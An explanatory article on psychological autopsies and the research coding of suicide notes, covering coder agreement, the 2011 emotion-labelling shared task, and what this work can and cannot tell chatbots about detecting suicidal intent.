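# Can the coding of suicide notes guide how chatbots detect and respond to suicidal intent?

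## What are a psychological autopsy and a coded suicide note?

A suicide note is a message that a person writes before dying by suicide, usually to family or friends. Since the 1950s, researchers have collected these notes and sorted their contents into categories, called codes, such as hopelessness, farewell and instructions. Some of the same researchers also helped develop the psychological autopsy that decade. It is a reconstruction of a dead person's state of mind from interviews, records and personal documents.

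When someone types "they'd all manage fine without me", a chatbot has seconds to reply, before any outcome is known and usually with little information about who wrote the message or why. Suicide notes are the best-known texts by people who went on to die by suicide, so decades of studying them might help a chatbot interpret such a message. Whether notes can help depends first on how much a note shows by itself and how much of its meaning comes from what an investigator learns elsewhere.

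Readers in distress can call or text 988 in the United States and Canada, call Samaritans on 116 123 in the United Kingdom and Ireland, or contact a local crisis line or emergency number elsewhere.

### The coroner's problem

American death certification recognises four modes of death: natural, accident, suicide and homicide. The physical cause often doesn't settle the mode, because the same injury can result from an accident or a deliberate act. In *The Psychological Autopsy* (1977), the psychologist Edwin Shneidman estimated that the mode is unclear, or "equivocal", in 5 to 20 percent of deaths that need certifying. In 1958 Theodore Curphey, the chief medical examiner and coroner of Los Angeles County, had a number of such deaths that his toxicologists and investigators could not classify. He asked for help from Shneidman and Norman Farberow, who directed the Los Angeles Suicide Prevention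 Center. Shneidman coined the term "psychological autopsy" for the work they then did with the psychiatrist Robert Litman.

Accounts of how the psychological autopsy began differ a little. *Evolution of the Psychological Autopsy Over 50 Years* (Botello, Noguchi and colleagues, 2011), which gives the coroner's perspective, dates its first use to 1960. An encyclopedia entry, *Autopsy, Psychological*, identifies Gregory Zilboorg's investigation of 93 suicides among New York police officers between 1934 and 1940 as a probable forerunner.

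The procedure was mostly conversation. Shneidman telephoned a relative, visited the home and asked what the dead person had been like. He listed sixteen topics, including the person's usual reaction to stress, recent upsets, changes in habits, and plans or successes that suggested a will to live, but he warned investigators not to follow the list slavishly. He also avoided questions that gave away their purpose. To find out whether someone had stopped eating, he asked about favourite foods and let the relative mention any recent change unprompted. One widow showed him a suicide note she had hidden from the police, which was more useful for classifying the death than any interview technique.

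Investigators first used the psychological autopsy to settle the mode of death. They soon also asked why the person died and why at that particular time, questions that matter even when the death was clearly a suicide. Shneidman also hoped that studying past deaths would yield clues for judging intent in living people, which is roughly the hope behind applying these methods to chatbots.

Current practice is similar but also draws on material from phones. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Suicide Under the Microscope* (2026) describes a project that the psychiatrist Paul Nestadt began in 2020. His team held 17 long interviews about 13 people who had died aged 15 to 21. The team also reads medical records, text messages and any notes, some of which the young people had left on their phones. In Puerto Rico, a 2024 law requires officials to carry out psychological autopsies on suicide deaths.

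### Everyone interviewed knows the ending

The main criticism of the method is that informants already know how the person died. When a mother describes her son's last month, an evening when he went to bed early may now look to her like withdrawal. Kaya, Erdem and colleagues (2026), in *The epistemology of death*, call this retrospective reconstruction bias and add that informants recall the earlier changes less accurately than the late ones. Pirkis, Nicholas and Gunnell raise the related problem for research that bereaved relatives have more to report because they have gone over the events in considerable detail.

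The bias can also run against finding warning signs. Parents tend to remember a dead child kindly, as *Differences between children and adolescents who commit suicide and their peers* (2012) notes, but a diagnosis of depression may also appeal to them because it explains the death. Informants also contradict one another, and there is no agreed rule for how many to interview. Studies have used from one to ten per case, according to *How to integrate proxy data from two informants in life event assessment* (2018). Some relatives will not talk at all, and Oguzhanoglu, Ugurlu and colleagues (2018), in *A Psychological and Social Perspective on Completed Suicides in Western Anatolia, Turkey*, had no interview for 19 of their 53 cases.

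Researchers have responded with standardised interviews and control groups. In a standardised interview, the investigator puts a diagnostic questionnaire written for patients to the informant, who answers on the dead person's behalf. *The Role of Adolescence in Development Paths Toward Suicide* (2020) used this procedure, checked the answers against hospital files and diaries, and cited an earlier validation study of agreement between interviewers. That study measured agreement with kappa, a statistic on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, and found values above 0.84 for most major psychiatric disorders and above 0.65 for personality disorders. These values suggest that the interviewers were consistent, but they are weaker evidence that the informants were accurate, since two careful interviewers can record the same answer distorted by hindsight and agree perfectly.

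In a case-control study, researchers ask the same questions about people who did not die by suicide and look for differences. Conner, Chapman and colleagues, in *Introducing the psychological autopsy methodology checklist*, call this design the research standard for studying recent risk factors after a death, and offer sixteen items for judging how well a study has carried it out. Choosing the controls is difficult. The family of a living person has no death to explain, so its memories are not comparable to those of a family bereaved by suicide. The family of someone who died in an accident is also grieving, but Pirkis and colleagues warn that people who died of other causes can make a skewed comparison group.

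The 2012 study of children and adolescents used both kinds of control. On some measures, the young people who had died by suicide and those who had died in accidents both appeared to have had fewer problems than living children. The most likely explanation is that bereaved parents under-report problems, whatever the cause of death. Without the accident group, researchers could easily have mistaken this pattern for something specific to suicide.

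The reply to the critics is decent, but researchers have applied it unevenly. A systematic review, *Psychological autopsy studies of suicide* (2003), called the method the most direct technique then available for linking earlier events to suicide, and it is hard to name a better one. But *Is there still a place for psychological autopsy in suicide research?* (2024), a review of 22 papers, still found a lack of standardisation among the method's weaknesses. Snider, Hane and Berman, in *Standardizing the Psychological Autopsy*, had already proposed a common template for legal cases, where judges must decide whether to admit such evidence. In 2026, Kaya and colleagues found no universally accepted protocol.

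### A coded note is a different thing

A psychological autopsy may include a suicide note as one source among several. Oguzhanoglu and colleagues reviewed investigators' reports, eyewitness statements, hospital records, court documents and any suicide note before anyone telephoned the family.

Coding is a separate research method, and researchers often use it without an autopsy. They take a collection of notes, divide each into passages and assign codes under written rules. An invented line such as "Anna has the spare keys" would go under instructions. "You'll be better off without me" would go under perceived burdensomeness, the belief that others would be better off without one. A second reader codes the same passages independently, and the researchers calculate how far the two agree. They don't need to interview relatives or read medical records. The result is a count of themes across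 many writers, rather than the account of one person that an autopsy produces.

Leenaars, Dieserud and Wenckstern (2020), in *The Mask of Suicide*, treat interviews and documents as separate sources with opposite weaknesses. Interviews record what survivors believe about the dead person, which may differ from what that person believed. Early researchers studied notes partly to avoid this problem, because the writer of a note is the only witness without hindsight. However, notes provide less context. Leenaars and colleagues cite the suicide researcher Ronald Maris, who compared a document to a snapshot of an event that needs a full-length film.

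*The Psychological Autopsy* (Jacobs and Klein-Benheim, 1995) describes a case that suggests how much a suicide note can leave out. Mr. P., the 55-year-old chief executive of a bank, died by suicide after a period of trouble over bad loans. His note expressed concern for his family, fear that they would lose their wealth, and the belief that his death would solve the problem. A coder who had only the note could reasonably record money worries and concern for others.

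The autopsy added evidence from Mr. P.'s wife, secretary, colleagues and medical records. He had no psychiatric history. He had been looking after his health, and his wife had noticed no change in how he ate or slept. His fear for his position at the bank was realistic. Jacobs and Klein-Benheim concluded that he had not been clinically depressed, and that his self-esteem had depended so heavily on providing for his family that he could not bear to fail at it. This mattered legally because the case was a compensation claim, which depended on whether an injury from his work had caused the death. The judge dismissed the claim. Their interpretation of the note is open to doubt, since nobody could ask Mr. P. about it. The note alone could not have supported that interpretation, and the same sentences would have meant something different given a different life history.

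Coding notes alone also leaves out everyone who wrote nothing and whatever the writers kept to themselves. *Difference between suicide note leavers and other suicides*, a German autopsy study by Lang, Brieger and colleagues, reports that 58 percent of 612 people left no note. Leenaars and colleagues interviewed 120 informants about 20 suicides in Norway, and about 80 percent of the informants described concealment. That figure may be too high, since people surprised by a death have good reason to believe that the person hid the signs. Evidence from the Johns Hopkins project relies less on memory. Only two of the 13 young people had shown warning signs in their social media posts, and some had stopped posting or deleted their accounts. Thirteen cases are too few to give a reliable proportion, but they do show that text without warning signs doesn't prove the writer is safe.

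### Ideation, intent, plan and attempt

A code records what a passage is about. Clinicians use separate terms to describe how close the writer is to acting. The fragments below are invented.

Suicidal ideation means thinking about ending one's life, with or without any wish to act, as in "some nights I think about ending my life". Suicidal intent means some degree of resolve to act on such thoughts, as in "I've decided, I'm going to end my life". A plan means the person has worked out details such as when or where, as in "I've chosen the day". An attempt is an act that the person carried out with at least some intent to die, and survived, as in "I tried to end my life last spring".

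These four terms do not describe a fixed sequence. A person may have a plan but no present resolve to use it, or may act with hardly any plan, and an attempt may lie years in the past. Shneidman complained that labels like "threatened" and "attempted" conceal how strong the impulse was. He proposed rating what he called lethality, the probability that a particular person will die by suicide today, tomorrow or the next day, as opposed to next month. A responder would most like to know this probability, but none of the four terms provides it.

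Many remarks also fit none of the definitions when someone makes them. Aubrey DeVinney, who sat in on all 17 of the Johns Hopkins interviews, cites meta-analyses that found disclosures in about half of suicide deaths, and she suspects that some of the other half disclosed in less explicit ways. One of the young people had made a passing remark about a school event that sounded like small talk at the time but, in hindsight, implied no expectation of being there the following year. A detector sensitive enough to catch that remark would also flag many teenagers who were only bored with school events.

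### How to score a detector

Researchers describe that trade-off with a few measures, and an invented example can illustrate them. Suppose people send a chatbot 10,000 messages, 100 of which express suicidal intent, and a detector flags some of them.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent present | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Intent absent | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

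Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the detector flags, here 80 of 100, or 80 percent. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag, here 9,405 of 9,900, or 95 percent. Precision, the share of flagged messages that are true cases, is much lower. It is 80 of 575, or about 14 percent, so roughly six flags in seven are false alarms.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, which is twice their product divided by their sum. It ranges from 0 to 1 and is low if either of them is low. Here it is about 0.24.

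Precision is low mostly because of the base rate, the share of all messages that express intent, which is 1 percent in this example. The flag is still quite informative. Its likelihood ratio is 16, meaning that it is 16 times as common among messages with intent as among those without (80 percent against 5 percent). But because so few messages express intent, even a 5 percent error rate among the other 9,900 produces 495 false flags, compared with 80 correct ones.

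If half the messages in the test set express intent, the same detector's precision rises to 94 percent and its F1 to 0.86, while its sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The table's first row also depends on someone deciding which 100 messages express intent. That person is usually a human reader who has only the text, much like a coder with Mr. P.'s note.

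## How do researchers code a suicide note, and how far do coders agree?

Before coding a note, researchers have to decide how far coders may read beyond its words. For example, one coder might file the invented line "Enjoy the house" under instructions about property, while another might hear sarcasm and record anger. Leenaars and colleagues call these the manifest and latent levels. A manifest reading has to be obvious to everyone. A latent reading concerns motives or assumptions that the writer never states, and two careful coders may infer different ones.

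Researchers have mostly coded suicide notes by sorting passages according to what they explicitly say, counting words in each category, or testing the note against a theory of suicide. Testing a note against a theory depends heavily on the coder's judgement, which counting words does not require.

### Sorting by manifest content

The simplest schemes assign each note a single type. *Genuine and Simulated Suicide Notes* (Ioannou and Debowska, 2014) describes the six types used by the sociologist Jerry Jacobs: pleas for forgiveness, illness notes with an apology, illness notes without one, direct accusations, wills, and instructions. But a writer may apologise, explain a debt and leave instructions for feeding the dog in the same few lines. For this reason, *Understanding for Prevention*, which grouped the notes described in forensic reports by theme, gave some notes several codes.

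Ioannou and Debowska coded in finer detail. They split 66 notes, half genuine and half elicited, into "thought units" and identified what each unit did in the text. For example, the invented sentence "Sorry about the car, Dad, you were always good to me" contains an apology and a kind description of someone else. They started with an earlier researcher's dictionary of 75 variables and wrote down any clause that fitted none of them. They eventually added eight content variables, including anger and reassurance, and two style variables. They dropped eleven variables that never occurred, leaving 74.

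They then recorded each variable as present or absent, so a note with one apology counted the same as a note with ten. To find themes, they measured how often each pair of variables occurred together. If ten notes contain an apology or an expression of love, and four of them contain both, the score for that pair is 0.4. A program plotted the variables so that those that often occurred together were close to each other, and the researchers looked at the plot and named its regions, for example "planned escape".

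The procedure is easy to follow, and most individual decisions need little judgement until the end, when someone has to interpret a region of a plot and name it. The researchers had also adapted the codebook to these 66 notes, and a variable that never occurred in them could easily appear in the next collection.

### Counting words by category

Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC) is a program that looks up each word of a text in a built-in dictionary and reports the share of words that fall into categories such as family, sadness, religion and death. Pestian, Matykiewicz and colleagues (2012), in *Sentiment Analysis of Suicide Notes*, ran the 2007 version on a large collection of genuine notes, which averaged 102 words. Positive emotion words made up about 5.5 percent of a note on average, negative emotion words 2.1 percent and death words 0.7 percent, or less than one death word in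 a note of average length.

Two people who run the program on the same text get the same numbers, so coders can't disagree. But a plain dictionary lookup ignores context. It finds a positive word in the invented sentence "I was never happy here", and it counts a routine "love" before a signature as much as a declaration. Yang, Willis and colleagues (2012), in *A Hybrid Model for Automatic Emotion Recognition in Suicide Notes*, point out that "forgive" can indicate guilt or forgiveness, depending on who is to forgive whom. They also found sentences that human coders had marked as angry although they contained no angry words, along the lines of "I never found out where she put my records".

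Researchers can also learn very little from the percentage of death words in a note only a few words long. The highest share in any note was 33.33 percent, which one death word would produce in a three-word note, the shortest in the collection.

### Testing a note against a theory

Antoon Leenaars, a Canadian psychologist, has spent four decades on the most ambitious approach, which starts with a theorist's claims and checks whether they match the notes. In *A Predictive Approach to Freud's Formulations Regarding Suicide* (1984), Leenaars and Balance deduced 25 "protocol sentences" from Freud's writing, each describing something that notes should contain if Freud was right. Independent judges then marked which of the 25 they could find in each of 33 genuine and 33 elicited notes. In *An Empirical Investigation of Shneidman's Formulations Regarding Suicide*, Leenaars and Balance repeated the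 exercise with 50 sentences derived from Shneidman.

From this work Leenaars built a model with eight clusters, five about the person's inner state and three about relationships. In *Suicide Notes, Communication, and Ideation*, he describes a Thematic Guide for Suicide Prediction with eight subscales. He meant it for anything a person says or writes, so in principle someone could apply it to a chat. The clusters vary widely in how much the coder has to infer.

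| Cluster | What the judge looks for | How much inference |
|---|---|---|
| **Inside the person** | | |
| Unbearable pain | Anguish, helplessness or hopelessness, with death as the solution | Little, if the writer names the pain |
| Cognitive constriction | Tunnel vision and either-or thinking | Some: words like "only" and "never" are visible, but rigid thinking is a conclusion |
| Indirect expressions | Contradictory feelings, and reasons of which the writer is unaware | Little for an open contradiction, a great deal for an unconscious reason |
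| Inability to adjust | Mental disorder, or paralysis in the face of problems | A lot, without a clinical history |
| Weakened resilience | Too little capacity to adapt to adversity | A lot, since this describes a person over years |
| **Between people** | | |
| Disturbed relations | A lasting problem with a person, or with something like work or health | Little, if the writer describes it |
| Rejection-aggression | A loss felt as rejection, and anger that may turn on the self | Some for the rejection, more for the anger |
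| Identification-egression | An intense bond with someone or something lost, and a wish to escape | Little for the escape, a lot for the bond |

An invented line such as "I can't carry this any more, and there's only one way out" gives a judge decent grounds for coding pain and constriction, but hardly any for coding weakened resilience unless the judge already believes that suicidal people lack resilience. The main weakness of the approach is that a judge who knows the theory can find it in a wide range of sentences. Some of the definitions are also broad. "Disturbed relations" can include a person's relation to a job, their health or an ideal, so most unhappy letters would meet the definition.

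Leenaars and colleagues concede that latent coding may be subjective. One remedy they describe is David Foulkes's scoring system, which sets written rules for spotting distortions in a text. In 78 of their 120 Norwegian interviews, the informant spoke openly of concealment by the person who had died. Through latent coding, the judges inferred concealment in another 17.

Leenaars and colleagues write that judges using the scheme have agreed more than 85 percent of the time, both in their own studies and in independent ones. This figure is hard to judge without knowing how often each cluster was marked, because judges will often agree by chance on a cluster they mark in nearly every note. Suppose two judges each mark a cluster as present in 90 percent of notes, at random. They will agree on 82 percent of notes by chance (81 percent where both mark it and 1 percent where neither does). Agreement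 of 85 percent would then give a kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of only about 0.17. The same percentage would be much more impressive for a rarer cluster.

Other researchers have used the procedure. In *Understanding and differentiating late adulthood suicide within a life-span developmental perspective*, two practising psychologists worked with 48 protocol sentences and reached an average "rater concordance" of 0.782. In *Suicide notes*, Niveau, Frioud and colleagues had two independent raters apply the procedure to 78 notes from Geneva. *A Thematic Analysis of Suicide Notes* (1999) applied the guide to 45 notes from Northern Ireland but used coroners' inquest papers to interpret them. This is sensible if the aim is to understand the dead, but the result doesn't show what a reader could have found in the notes alone. According to the same paper, nobody knew whether the guide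 was useful for prevention.

### Sixteen emotions, fifteen labels

The largest test of manifest coding was a 2011 shared task, a competition in which many teams build systems for the same data and the organisers score them all in the same way. Pestian's group at Cincinnati Children's Hospital Medical Center used notes by 1,319 people who had died by suicide, collected by Shneidman and the hospital between 1950 and 2011. A professional typed the notes, and three reviewers corrected the typing but kept the writers' own spelling mistakes. To protect privacy, the group renamed every woman Jane and every man John, gave them all the surname Johnson, shifted the dates and replaced every address with the hospital's.

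The group asked coders to identify sixteen "emotions": seven negative (guilt, hopelessness, sorrow, anger, blame, fear and abuse), seven positive (love, thankfulness, hopefulness, happiness, peacefulness, pride and forgiveness), and two others, instructions and information. Descriptions of the data usually mention fifteen, because the data that teams received combined happiness and peacefulness into one label, as Yang and colleagues' list shows. Even the combined label appeared only 25 times in the 600 notes on which teams trained their systems. The task's other 300 notes served as the test.

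Instructions and information are not emotions, yet they accounted for 44 percent of the labels in the training notes. The omissions matter more for a chatbot. The list has no label for perceived burdensomeness, so coders would have to label an invented line such as "you'll all do better once I'm gone" as guilt or hopelessness, or leave it unlabeled. It also has no label for farewell or for suicidal intent. Marking intent presumably seemed unnecessary in a collection of suicide notes.

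### Three coders and two sentences

At least three people coded each note in the task. Pestian and colleagues illustrate how they compared coders with a made-up note of two sentences. (It uses "hate", which was not one of the sixteen labels.)

| | "I hate you" | "I love you" |
|---|---|---|
| Coder 1 | hate | love |
| Coder 2 | anger, hate | love |
| Coder 3 | anger, blame | love |
| Majority | anger, hate | love |

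All three coders agree about the second sentence. They all noticed hostility in the first but labelled it differently, which would count as total disagreement if only identical answers counted as agreement. The researchers therefore gave partial credit for shared labels. To calculate the distance between two coders, they doubled the number of labels the two shared, divided that by the total number of labels the two used (counting a shared label once for each coder), and subtracted the result from 1. Coders 1 and 2 share one label and used three in total, so their distance is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. Coders 2 and 3 share one label and used four, so theirs is 1 − 2/4 = 1/2. Coders 1 and 3 share no labels, so their distance is 1.

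Those three distances average 0.61, and the distances for the second sentence average 0, so the observed disagreement for the whole note is about 0.31. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of this observed disagreement to the disagreement expected if the coders' answers had no connection to the sentences. The average distance between all pairs of the six answers, regardless of sentence, gives an estimate of 0.72 for the expected disagreement. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.306/0.722, or about 0.58.

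On the real notes, alpha was 0.546 by sentence and 0.535 by word, slightly lower than in the three-person example. Both figures are below 0.667, which Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, recommended as the minimum for tentative conclusions. He recommended 0.8 for firm ones. By that standard, it is generous to call the agreement good, as Cincinnati Children's *Suicide Notes Database* page does. Pestian and colleagues defend the result more modestly, noting that an earlier shared task on radiology reports had reached only 0.61 and that people bring different psychological perspectives to emotional material.

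The competition needed one answer for each sentence, so the organisers kept any label that at least two coders had assigned. In the example, they would drop "blame" because only coder 3 chose it. In roughly 37 percent of sentences in the real data, a coder assigned a label that no other coder chose. The organisers asked coders to review the notes with the worst agreement, but not all the coders finished.

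About half the sentences in the task ended up with no label. Some contained no emotion, but in others a reader had marked one and the majority had not agreed. The final data do not distinguish between the two. If one reader in three finds hopelessness in a sentence, that reader may have misread it or may be the only one who noticed. Majority voting always treats the minority reading as a mistake. That is reasonable for a competition, but a cautious person would hesitate to interpret a message from someone in distress that way.

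### Bereaved readers

Most of the coders in Pestian's study had lost someone to suicide. His group contacted about 1,500 members of online communities, mainly support groups for the bereaved, and called those who took part "vested volunteers". Applicants had to be at least 21, have English as their main language and be willing to read 50 notes. They described their loss in an email, then practised on ten notes. Anyone who matched the reference answers at least half the time could go on. A note took 4.4 minutes on average, so all 50 took well over three hours. Of the 169 people who completed the training, 64 finished everything.

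About 70 percent of the group were bereaved, 18 percent were mental health professionals and 12 percent had some other connection. Nine in ten were women.

The organisers doubted that they could have run the task without these volunteers. Bereaved readers may also have had an advantage over hired ones. Most notes are addressed to family or friends, and someone who has received such a note, or searched for one, may notice a reproach or reassurance that a stranger would miss.

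The same experience could mislead the volunteers. A mother who blames herself for her son's death may find blame in a neutral sentence, or avoid seeing blame that is there. Leenaars and colleagues describe a similar problem in interviews, where shame can lead the closest relatives to look outside the family for explanations. The effect is probably weaker in coders, who have less to defend when reading a stranger's note. Pestian and colleagues were not sure whether their choice of coders had biased the results. Their preliminary analysis suggested that the volunteers used a smaller set of labels than mental health professionals did, so a panel of clinicians might have produced different "correct" answers for the same notes.

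Bereavement is unlikely to be the main reason for the modest agreement, however, since agreement was only slightly higher in a later collection. The 2011 notes were withdrawn over privacy concerns, and Ghosh, Ekbal and Bhattacharyya (2020), in *CEASE, a Corpus of Emotion Annotated Suicide notes in English*, gathered about 205 others from news sites, blogs and a book. They allowed one of the same fifteen labels per sentence. Their expanded version has 4,932 sentences from over 350 notes and allows up to three labels per sentence. Ghosh, Ekbal and Bhattacharyya (2022), in *Deep cascaded multitask framework for detection of temporal orientation, sentiment and emotion*, report an alpha of 0.61 among the expanded version's three annotators. The comparison is loose because the notes are different and published notes may be unusual. Still, people seem simply to disagree about which emotion a sentence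 expresses.

### What the winning system learned

Twenty-four teams with a total of 106 members submitted results in 2011. Yang's team at the Open University came first with an F1 of 0.61 (precision 0.58, sensitivity 0.65), and the lowest F1 was 0.30.

The winning system combined several methods. One part looked for 984 emotional words and phrases and weighted each by how reliably it had appeared with a label in the training notes. Another part learned to pick out the few words in a sentence that carried the emotion. Three standard classifiers labeled the sentence as a whole, and a voting rule merged the results. The system had trouble with rare labels, because the training notes had 820 examples of instructions but only six of forgiveness. The official score pooled all labels, so a team could rank well even if its system rarely identified forgiveness correctly.

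Pestian and colleagues concluded that many systems came close to the coders' own agreement and that human-like performance was within reach. However, the F1 score of 0.61 and the alpha of 0.546 measure different things. Alpha measures how far individual coders agree with one another, corrected for chance, while F1 measures how well a system matches the majority's answers, without that correction. Pestian and colleagues acknowledge later in the paper that the relation between the two measures is unclear.

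Some of the systems' errors are also debatable. In three cases, every system assigned a label that the reference answers lacked. One of those sentences contains the words "I love you", and all the systems labelled it love. In another, the writer announces the suicide and asks the reader to notify the police. The systems labelled it instructions, while the majority of coders had agreed on no label. The reference answers are hard to defend here, because the second sentence states suicidal intent very plainly but entered the data without a label.

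Even a perfect score would not have made the winning system a detector of suicide risk. Everyone who wrote these notes died by suicide, so a system cannot learn from them how people who die differ from people who don't. It can learn which label two out of three readers, most of them bereaved, would give to a sentence, which could be useful for tasks such as sorting a large archive. If it labels a sentence "hopelessness", that means readers would probably call the sentence hopeless. Judging how much danger the writer is in would require data on what happened to people afterwards.

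### Language models as coders

Most recent tests of language models have used texts about people who died rather than notes they wrote. Since 2011, researchers have moved from training a system on thousands of coded sentences to giving a general model the codebook and a few worked examples. *Deductively coding psychosocial autopsy interview data* tested this approach on 38 interviews with bereaved people, comparing the model's codes with a researcher's. *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents* condensed the manual for human coders into a prompt with eight examples for GPT-4o mini. In trials without the examples, the model had trouble distinguishing suicide-related language from more general signs of depression or anxiety.

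The scores are somewhat higher than in 2011, though the texts and codes differ too much for a strict comparison. *Characterizing Online Activities Contributing to Suicide Mortality among Youth* (2025) used a model to code narratives of young people's deaths. The model's F1 was 0.95 on the factual question of whether a narrative mentioned any online activity, and between 0.65 and 0.75 on most themes, which require interpretation. It scored poorly on two themes, and the human coders also agreed poorly on those. Results were similar for chat logs. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), kappa was 0.61 among human coders and 0.57 between the model and the human majority.

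Agreement with human codes is an imperfect test even of how accurately a model reads a text, because the human codes are sometimes wrong. In *Uncovering Intervention Opportunities for Suicide Prevention with Language Model Assistants* (2025), a suicide prevention expert reviewed 300 codings of narratives about suicide deaths. Where the model Llama-3-70B and the original annotator had disagreed, the expert sided with the model in 38 percent of cases. Where they had agreed, the expert thought both were wrong in 13 percent. In *Automating thematic review of prevention of future deaths reports*, Osian, Dutta and colleagues (2026) tested a model on coroners' reports about child suicides and added a separate check by blinded clinicians.

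The best models of late 2026 are much stronger than Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o mini, and would probably apply a codebook more consistently. Consistency would help most with codes that people already agree on, such as "instructions". When one reader codes a sentence as hopeless and two others leave it uncoded, a better model can only predict that vote more accurately.

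## What do suicide notes contain, and who leaves them?

The psychiatrist Tom Foster, in *Suicide note themes and suicide prevention* (2003), counted the themes in 42 notes from a psychological autopsy study in Northern Ireland. The writer apologised or expressed shame in 74 percent of the notes, expressed love in 60 percent, and found life too much to bear in 48 percent. Instructions appeared in 36 percent, and hopelessness in only 21 percent (nine notes).

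The figure for hopelessness is surprisingly low, given how closely most people associate it with suicide. With only 42 notes, the true share among similar writers could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 36 percent, but even at 36 percent, most notes would lack it.

The figure depends partly on how Foster separated two similar themes. To use invented examples, "I can't do another winter of this" would count as finding life unbearable, while "it's never going to get better" would count as hopelessness. Only about one in five notes expressed hopelessness as such, but between 48 and 69 percent contained at least one of the two themes. The share is 48 percent if every hopeless writer also called life unbearable, and 69 percent if no note contained both themes.

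### More affection than hostility

Affection is common in other collections too. In *Emotional Content of Suicide Notes* (1959), Tuckman, Kleiner and Lavell sorted 165 notes from Philadelphia by emotional tone. Over half showed gratitude, affection or concern for other people's welfare, while 24 percent were hostile or negative toward the writer or the outside world, and about a quarter showed no feeling.

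*Profiling Chilean Suicide Note-Writers through Content Analysis* (Ceballos-Espinoza and Chávez-Hernández, 2016) provides the most detailed figures. It covers 203 notes by 96 people whose deaths Chile's national investigative police recorded between 2010 and 2012. The writers were 14 to 91 years old. A third of the notes included no reason for the suicide.

| Theme | Northern Ireland, 42 notes | Chile, 203 notes | Philadelphia, 165 notes |
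|---|---|---|---|
| Apology | 74% (with shame) | 70% (forgiveness, love, affection or idealisation) | – |
| Love | 60% | 42% (fondness, love or dependence on others) | Over half (gratitude, affection or concern) |
| Life too much to bear | 48% | 42% (wish to escape, or farewell) | – |
| Hopelessness | 21% | 40% (with fatalism, frustration or tiredness) | – |
| Instructions | 36% | 29% | – |
| Saying goodbye | – | 26% | – |
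| Hostility | – | 17% (toward others) | 24% (with negative feelings about oneself) |
| No feeling | – | – | 25% |

A dash means there is no comparable figure. The other figures are only loosely comparable, because each codebook combines different things. The Chilean 40 percent for hopelessness, for example, includes people who wrote that they were tired or frustrated. When the same researchers coded the reasons writers gave for dying, a category covering hopelessness, lack of purpose, depression and low self-esteem came to 23.6 percent. Explicit hopelessness was therefore probably a minority theme in Chile too.

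Roughly a third of notes contain instructions about money, children, belongings or the funeral. These are often mundane, like the invented line "the car insurance is due on the 4th". Goodbyes are rarer than one might expect, perhaps because many writers felt that the note itself was the goodbye.

Suicide notes are probably so affectionate because most are letters to people the writer knew. In Chile, 52 percent were addressed to family, 17 percent to a spouse or partner and 12 percent to friends. A father writing to his daughter for the last time has more reason to tell her that he loves her and that she isn't to blame than to describe how hopeless he feels. Tuckman and his colleagues thought that the positive or neutral feeling in most notes should make the outlook for treating suicidal people more promising, if someone could identify them in time. That may be true, but the notes are weak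 evidence for it, because they record what writers chose to tell their families, and a writer who expressed love may still have felt hopeless.

Stella, Swanson and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive networks detect structural patterns and emotional complexity in suicide notes*, also found a positive tone, without human coders. They built a network from 139 notes in English by linking each word to the one that followed it, then looked up how pleasant people in an earlier survey had rated each word. They replaced negated words with their opposites, so "not good" became "bad". Of the 2,075 different words in the network, 1,054 were positive and 426 negative.

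That ratio is less striking than it looks, because everyday English also has more pleasant words than unpleasant ones, and each word counts equally whether one person used it once or it appears in every note. A more useful finding is that the last sentence of a note, about 16 words on average, was markedly more emotional than the rest, with more fear and sadness but also more joy and trust.

The same researchers found that writers mixed positive and negative emotions more than mentally healthy people did. However, the healthy people had each listed ten words for their feelings over the past month instead of writing a letter, so the different formats may explain some of the difference.

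### Most notes are short

Notes in the Cincinnati collection averaged 102 words, and the longest had 888. The 139 notes in the network study averaged 120 words, after the researchers excluded four with fewer than two sentences. *A qualitative analysis of suicide notes to understand suicidality in older adults*, by Cuperfain, Furqan and colleagues, examined 29 notes by people aged 65 and over who died in Toronto between 2003 and 2009. Those notes were longer, averaging 221 words, and ranged from six words to 1,095.

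A few very long notes raise these averages, so the typical note is probably shorter. *Suicide notes: Clinical and linguistic analysis* (Fernández-Cabana, Ceballos-Espinoza and colleagues, 2015) covers 80 people from the same Chilean police archive and combines everything each person left into one text. Among the 52 people who did not mention being a burden, the average text had 256 words, but half of them left 95 words or fewer.

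Length affects every percentage in the table above. A six-word note has room for one theme, perhaps two, while a thousand-word note has room for many. A theme's absence from a short note is therefore very weak evidence about the writer's state of mind. This matters particularly for burden, since the Chilean texts that mentioned it had a median length of 336 words, more than three times the median for the others.

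### How often writers call themselves a burden

Researchers have looked in notes for signs that the writers felt like a burden mainly because of the psychologist Thomas Joiner's interpersonal theory of suicide. According to the theory, people want to die when they feel both that they are a burden and that they do not belong, but they can act on that wish only after losing some of their fear of death and pain.

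*Perceived burdensomeness and suicidality* (Joiner, Pettit and colleagues, 2002) compared notes by people who died by suicide with notes by people who survived an attempt. Raters scored two samples of notes for a sense of being a burden, emotional pain, hopelessness, and the wish to control one's own feelings or other people. Only the sense of being a burden correlated with having died, and it still did after the researchers controlled for the other scores. Among those who died, it also correlated with using a more lethal method.

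A correlation like this does not show how common the theme is. In *Thwarted belongingness and perceived burdensomeness in suicide notes*, Gunn, Lester and colleagues (2012) counted how often it appeared in 261 notes from 1,091 consecutive suicides in Tasmania. Lester and Gunn then rated 664 notes, including 33 elicited ones and some by people who survived, in a study that Fernández-Cabana and colleagues summarise. In *Is perceived burdensomeness present in the lives of famous suicides?*, Lester and Gunn rated summaries of 72 biographies rather than notes.

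| Texts | Burden | Lack of belonging | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 261 notes, Tasmania | 10.3% | 30.7% | 4.2% |
| 664 notes, deaths and attempts | 15.5% | 42.5% | 9.5% |
| Notes by 80 people, Chile | 35% | 42.5% | 17.5% |
| 72 biographies | 15.3% | 90.3% | – |

The share of notes coded for burden is more than three times as high in the Chilean sample as in the Tasmanian one, even though Fernández-Cabana and colleagues adopted their criteria from the earlier studies. They counted any reference to being an emotional or financial burden, to others being better off, or to some good coming from the death. Their three judges agreed well, so careless coding probably doesn't explain the difference.

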